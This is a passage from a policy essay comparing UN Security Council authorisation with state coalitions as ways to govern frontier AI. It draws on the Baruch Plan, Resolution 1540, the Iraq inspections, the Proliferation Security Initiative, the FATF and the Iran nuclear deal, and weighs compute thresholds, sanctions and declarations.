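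Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons. Even so, Iran's response to the 2026 war affected far more than the states that had attacked it. Iran closed and mined the Strait of Hormuz, and its drones hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, according to Khachatryan. A coalition would have to expect similar retaliation against its members' neighbours and trade.

A nuclear-armed outsider could do far worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Middle powers could hardly risk bombing the United States or China. If those two led the coalition, most outsiders would have no nuclear weapons, but Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea might still be outside it. The paper considers strikes on data centres probably unnecessary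 because cyberattacks could be enough, but it advises building data centres far from cities in case strikes prove necessary.

### What Council authorisation would change

If the Council authorised force under Article 42, the coalition would not have to prove that an attack was imminent, because a threat to the peace would be enough. The target could no longer claim self-defence against the authorised force, and Article 2(5) of the Charter would forbid other UN members from helping it resist. If the Council instead ordered sanctions, members would not need to identify a rule that the target had broken or argue about which states counted as injured.

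Authorisation also makes it easier to find partners. In November 1990 the Council authorised force to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and more than thirty countries joined the American-led coalition. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation, France and Germany refused to take part, and Turkey's parliament would not let American troops invade from Turkish territory. A coalition that wanted to strike a distant data centre might need bases and permission to fly over several countries. Their governments would find it much easier to agree if the Council had authorised the strike.

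A Council resolution authorizing force would have to be explicit. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and claimed that earlier Council resolutions allowed the strikes. Russia and China disagreed. A resolution on AI should specify which facilities the coalition may attack, who may attack them and when the permission ends.

The veto would still protect the permanent members and their allies, and a resolution authorising force would not stop a nuclear-armed target from retaliating. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons since 2006 but has never authorised an attack on those weapons. China would probably veto such a resolution, and North Korea could shell Seoul even if one passed.

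## How earlier dangers fared in the Council, in coalitions and in both

Governments have tried both routes before. They brought the problems of the atomic bomb, terrorist weapons and Iraq's arsenal to the Security Council, and formed coalitions against weapons smuggling and money laundering. A few powers also made a deal with Iran over its nuclear programme, which the Council then endorsed. Each attempt helps show how long a regime for AI might take to start, whom it would bind, how well those bound by it would comply, and whether the strongest states would exempt themselves.

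### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the General Assembly set up a twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the Commission. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and it would license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would know at once that its owner was cheating. The Authority would also do all research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could detect misuse only if it knew more than anyone else.

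Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member could have vetoed such a penalty. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main reason was that there might be little time to debate punishment. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months.

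Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working. It could therefore have kept its bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first. Since only the United States had any, this would have disarmed it before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

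The Commission met 82 times in 28 weeks, Time reported. On 30 December it voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included the ban on vetoes, according to a newspaper article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where Baruch could not get rid of the veto without the agreement of every state that held one, including the Soviet Union. The plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to a Department of Energy history. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that would have approved the Commission's work.

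Neither government acted as if it expected the talks to succeed. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American plants ran at full capacity during the talks to make uranium for more bombs, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of those plants. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But his foreign minister had suggested it after the Americans criticised the Soviet position for ignoring inspection, so it was probably more a debating point than a concession.

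The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and in 1957 states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was much weaker than Baruch's Authority (*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*).

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945, so dropping the demand about the veto probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it remarkable that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. The plan shows that fear of a new technology can make a radical proposal official policy, at least for a few months.

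### Resolution 1540 after twenty-two years

The Council has been much quicker when its rules did not threaten the permanent members. In September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Seven months later the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which does not restrict governments' own arsenals. The five permanent members negotiated in private for most of that time, and the elected members had about five weeks with the full draft.

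About two-thirds of UN members had sent the resolution's committee a first report by April 2006. Security Council Report puts the total at 185 of 193 members in March 2026, so eight had still sent none after almost 22 years.

Reports are a poor measure of compliance, because a government can describe a good law that its customs officers never apply. The committee has no inspectors to check. In a document published by the United Nations, its chair still called full implementation "a long-term task" in November 2025. The committee's mandate now runs to November 2032. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government urged the Council to reverse "any action that might hinder" the committee's work. The committee works by consensus, as the Council's sanctions committees do.

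Most of the states that lag behind are probably short of lawyers and trained officials, and the committee helps them find donors. A similar rule on AI would face a different problem. If 185 states reported on their frontier developers but the United States and China did not, the reporting rate would look just as good, but the committee would know almost nothing about the systems that matter.

### Inspecting Iraq after a war

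Iraq is the main example of the Council inspecting a country without its real consent. In April 1991, five weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear materials, then let inspectors remove or destroy them. Sanctions that had cut off nearly all its oil exports would stay until it complied. Iraq gave its legal consent three days later, but it had little choice, with foreign troops still in the south of the country.

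The first inspectors arrived in May, and in June Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop them from photographing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. In September, officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the nuclear programme. Over the next few years, the inspectors still supervised the destruction of about 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

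The inspectors still took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. It revealed much more in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. These inspectors could go almost anywhere in a defeated country, and inspectors in the United States or China would have less access.

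Iraq also had trouble proving that it had obeyed. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of what it destroyed. The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, but they could not account for everything before the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. American investigators later found no significant stockpiles. A developer that claimed to have deleted a dangerous AI model would have the same difficulty, because a copy might fit on a single drive.

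Spying damaged the inspections too. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. China would remember this if the Council proposed inspecting its data centres, and American companies would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors.

### Boarding ships by consent

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. The incident led to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which the United States under President Bush launched with ten other states the following May. Within about three months the eleven had agreed on legally non-binding principles for intercepting weapons and related materials. The PSI has no treaty, budget or headquarters, which made it quick to start and easy to join, and more than 100 states now endorse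 it.

To board a ship on the high seas, a state generally needs permission from the country where the ship is registered. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with eleven countries, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together register a large share of the world's merchant shipping. Under several of these agreements, American officers may board if the other government does not reply within a few hours. States in an AI coalition could similarly agree in advance that silence for a fixed number of hours counts as permission to inspect a data centre. This would prevent delays, but a state could still refuse an inspection.

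Outsiders cannot judge how well the PSI works, because participating governments keep many interceptions secret. Its supporters point to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship diverted to Italy in October 2003 while carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. Libya renounced the programme two months later. Some officials involved said the operation would have happened without the PSI, so it is uncertain how much credit the initiative deserves.

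China and India have stayed out, and the participants concentrate on other countries' shipments. The United States also tried to include interception in Resolution 1540, but China had the word "interdict" removed from the draft. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, the Council called on states to inspect ships suspected of carrying North Korean arms, but only with the consent of the country where the ship was registered.

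### The blacklist against dirty money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had more success with countries that never joined it. The G7 leaders created it in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits through banks. It started with sixteen members and published forty recommendations nine months later. The recommendations are not a treaty, and members regularly review one another's laws.

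For its first decade, the FATF mostly influenced its own members. In June 2000 it published a list of fifteen countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, including the Bahamas, Israel, the Philippines and Russia. Banks in member countries had to take extra care with customers from these places, which made ordinary payments slower and more expensive. The FATF then threatened the Philippines with tougher measures unless it passed a law against money laundering by the end of September 2001. The president signed one a day before the deadline. Russia changed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. The FATF eventually listed 23 places in that campaign, and by October 2006 it had removed them all.

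Other causes may have helped, especially the drive against terrorist finance after September 2001. But the political scientist Julia Morse studied a later version of the list and found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster than unlisted ones. She attributes much of the difference to banks and investors, who treat a listing as a warning.

The FATF has done better at changing laws than at stopping crime. In 2022 it judged that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries because checking these customers costs more than they bring in.

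No member is formally exempt, and the FATF has put two members, Turkey and South Africa, on a milder "grey list". It has never listed the United States, although a 2016 review found serious weaknesses in how American authorities identified the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury excused American companies from reporting their owners. Much of the FATF's power comes from banks' fear of losing access to dollars, and other countries cannot use that fear against the United States.

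### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme used both routes. Britain, France and Germany began talks with Iran in 2003, and China, Russia and the United States joined them in 2006. The six powers reached an interim deal with Iran in November 2013 and a full one on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection by the IAEA. In return, the powers would lift sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 just six days later, because its permanent members had already negotiated it.

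Resolution 2231 also included an ingenious way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to perform, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Baruch had asked for much the same result in 1946, and the drafters achieved it without changing the Charter, though only against a state that had no veto.

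At first Iran kept to the deal's main limits, as the IAEA repeatedly confirmed. But in May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States and began to restore American sanctions. The Council's endorsement had not made staying in the deal a clear legal duty, and the United States, as a permanent member, could veto any penalty against itself. Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the limits. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, not far from the 90% usually considered weapons grade.

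The United States tried to bring back the UN sanctions in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members said it had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring them in August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. Only four members voted in September to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The mechanism formally worked, but two permanent members, Russia and China, refused to accept the outcome and called it void.

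### The six cases compared

The starting times below are only roughly comparable because a negotiation rarely has an obvious first day. For the Iraq inspections, the count starts at the end of the fighting.

| Case | Time to start | Whom it bound | How well they obeyed | Whether the strongest states were exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never started, despite 28 weeks of talks | Would have covered all states | Untested | Not in the end, but the US would have kept its bombs until controls worked |
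| Resolution 1540 | 7 months | All UN members, against non-state groups | 185 of 193 have reported; enforcement is uneven | Yes, for their own arsenals |
| Iraq inspections | 5 weeks to a resolution, under 3 months to the first inspection | Iraq | Iraq obstructed inspectors, but they destroyed many weapons | Yes |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | About 3 months | Nobody, apart from states with boarding agreements | Mostly secret | In practice |
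| Financial Action Task Force | 9 months to standards, 11 years to a blacklist | Nobody by treaty, but banks put pressure on outsiders | Well on paper, less well in practice | Not formally, but the US has never been listed |
| Iran nuclear deal | 20 months from interim to full deal, then 6 days in the Council | Mainly Iran | Iran largely complied until after the US left | Yes, and the US left without penalty |

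The Council sometimes acted faster than a coalition. Its Iraq resolution took weeks, while the FATF needed eleven years to put serious pressure on non-members. Speed depended more on whether the negotiating states had to give anything up. The Baruch Plan is the only one of the six that would have put the leading powers' own most valuable technology under international control, and it never started.

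### When the leading states are the source of the danger

This is discouraging for AI, because the most capable systems come from American and Chinese companies.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would see a similar AI plan the same way. By their account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

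AI may never provide such a balance. A country that can hit back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point at which more capable AI stops being useful. They add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, and that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI activity. The world had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. The AI intrusions of 2026 killed nobody, so they have given leaders much less reason to take risks for an agreement.

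Some differences from 1946 favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they did then, and that their interests were less directly opposed. The United States and China have since grown more suspicious of each other, but they still trade on a scale that the United States and the Soviet Union never did. A handful of firms make AI chips, while Baruch had no supply chain that narrow to work with.

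Some proposals for AI resemble Baruch's Authority. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in which only a multinational consortium could train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Another, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. As in Baruch's plan, a large training run anywhere else would be a clear sign of cheating. The main problem is also the same, because the leading country must hand its advantage to an institution that its rivals help to run.

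The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi wants Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to lead a treaty based on the Baruch Plan, and is trying to reach people who might persuade Trump. He argues that a perfect treaty among a hundred countries would not matter if the United States and China stayed out. The six cases partly support this argument. His confidence that Trump could be persuaded is less convincing, and he expresses it in an appeal for funds.

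The FATF is a better model for dealing with private companies. Governments made banks identify their customers, then judged one another's supervision and published the results. Governments could put similar duties on chip sellers and cloud providers, and a coalition could list countries that failed to supervise their AI developers. Companies elsewhere might then charge customers in those countries more or refuse to serve them. This would probably work against a small country that sheltered reckless developers, but it would work far less well against the United States, which supplies most of the chips and cloud services the coalition would threaten to withhold. Cautious cloud providers might also drop customers in poor countries, as banks did, which would confirm India's fear of being denied technology.

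### Rules that go out of date

An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate as the Iran deal, twenty months, could be obsolete before it took effect. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ after twenty months to cover equally capable models. After the seven months that Resolution 1540 took, it would have to drop by nearly half. Over the eleven years between the FATF's creation and its first blacklist, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 177,000, though the trend is unlikely to continue that long.

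The rules also have to change over time, so a fast start is not enough. The Council has not changed the main duties in Resolution 1540 since 2004. The FATF has revised its recommendations several times without its members having to ratify a new treaty each time. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review their compute threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be needed as often as "every couple of months". The Council is unlikely to act that often, which strengthens the case for leaving the thresholds to technical experts.

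Baruch's worry about slow punishment is also more serious for AI. He estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need about a year to make a bomb. A country that seized a data centre with a trained model on it could use the model the same day. Penalties agreed in advance would help, but inspectors would have to work during training, before there was a finished model to seize.

Stopping AI development only once the leading developers were close to superintelligence would be risky. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got the project's secrets despite extreme security, and Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a very secretive leader, so the leader would have little time for safety work at the end. A coalition could give its members more time, but only if those rivals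 joined or could not get enough chips.

### Declarations first, then a resolution

The Iran deal shows how fast the Council can act when its most powerful members have already agreed. Cleobury's proposal for military AI follows the same sequence. The five permanent members would each declare that they will never use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. The Council would then endorse these declarations and invite other nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment. If the Council could not agree on a resolution, the leaders of the five could issue a joint statement, as they did in January 2022 on preventing nuclear war.

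The nuclear powers' 1995 assurances, one of Cleobury's precedents, have not prevented nuclear intimidation. Ukraine was among the states they were meant to reassure, and Russian leaders have hinted at using nuclear weapons since Russia invaded it in 2022. Cleobury concedes that states can ignore Council resolutions, and that declarations are hard to verify and easy to withdraw. He values declarations as a quick first step that could build confidence for later negotiations.

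Every permanent member except Russia has already made a weaker promise about human control of nuclear weapons. But a promise like this would not restrain a company training a frontier model, so a promise would need different terms to help prevent loss of control of AI.

For frontier AI, the United States and China could start by declaring that they will test their companies' most capable models for agreed dangers before release, and that they will warn any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Both promises would build on what they have already discussed, and Britain, France and other states could make them too. The two governments would not need to exchange the most sensitive details of their tests at this stage, which matters because sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, as Jeffrey Ding found in his history of nuclear safety cooperation, reported by Hatz. Each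 side risks revealing secrets.

The Council could then take note of the declarations, which would require little of anyone and achieve little. It could instead urge all states to follow the same standards, as it did in Resolution 1617 of 2005 for the recommendations of the FATF, which the G7 had created sixteen years earlier. This would give other governments a standard to copy and leave the coalition free to update the details. Or it could make the duties binding under Chapter VII, ideally with an end date.

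A coalition of other states could begin in the same way if Washington or Beijing refused. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict outsiders' access to supplies such as chips. The Council might endorse the first two commitments. China would probably veto the third while it remained outside the group, so the coalition would have to leave the restrictions out of the resolution and impose them on its own.

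A mechanism like the one in Resolution 2231 would be much stronger. The Council could approve sanctions on states that fail to control dangerous AI projects, suspend them immediately, and let them take effect after a complaint unless it voted to keep them suspended. Britain, for instance, could complain about an American project and then veto the resolution to keep the sanctions suspended. The United States and China would therefore veto any such arrangement that covered them. It could realistically apply only to other countries, perhaps after the two leading powers have accepted limits of their own and want to stop everyone else from overtaking them.

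The order also leaves any agreement dependent on politics in its founding states. President Barack Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor withdrew from it by announcement. An American declaration on AI would be just as easy to withdraw. A treaty would be harder to leave, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which could take too long given how fast the technology is advancing. Congress could instead put the testing and warning duties into ordinary law, which needs fewer votes in the Senate and would still bind American companies if a later president withdrew the declaration.
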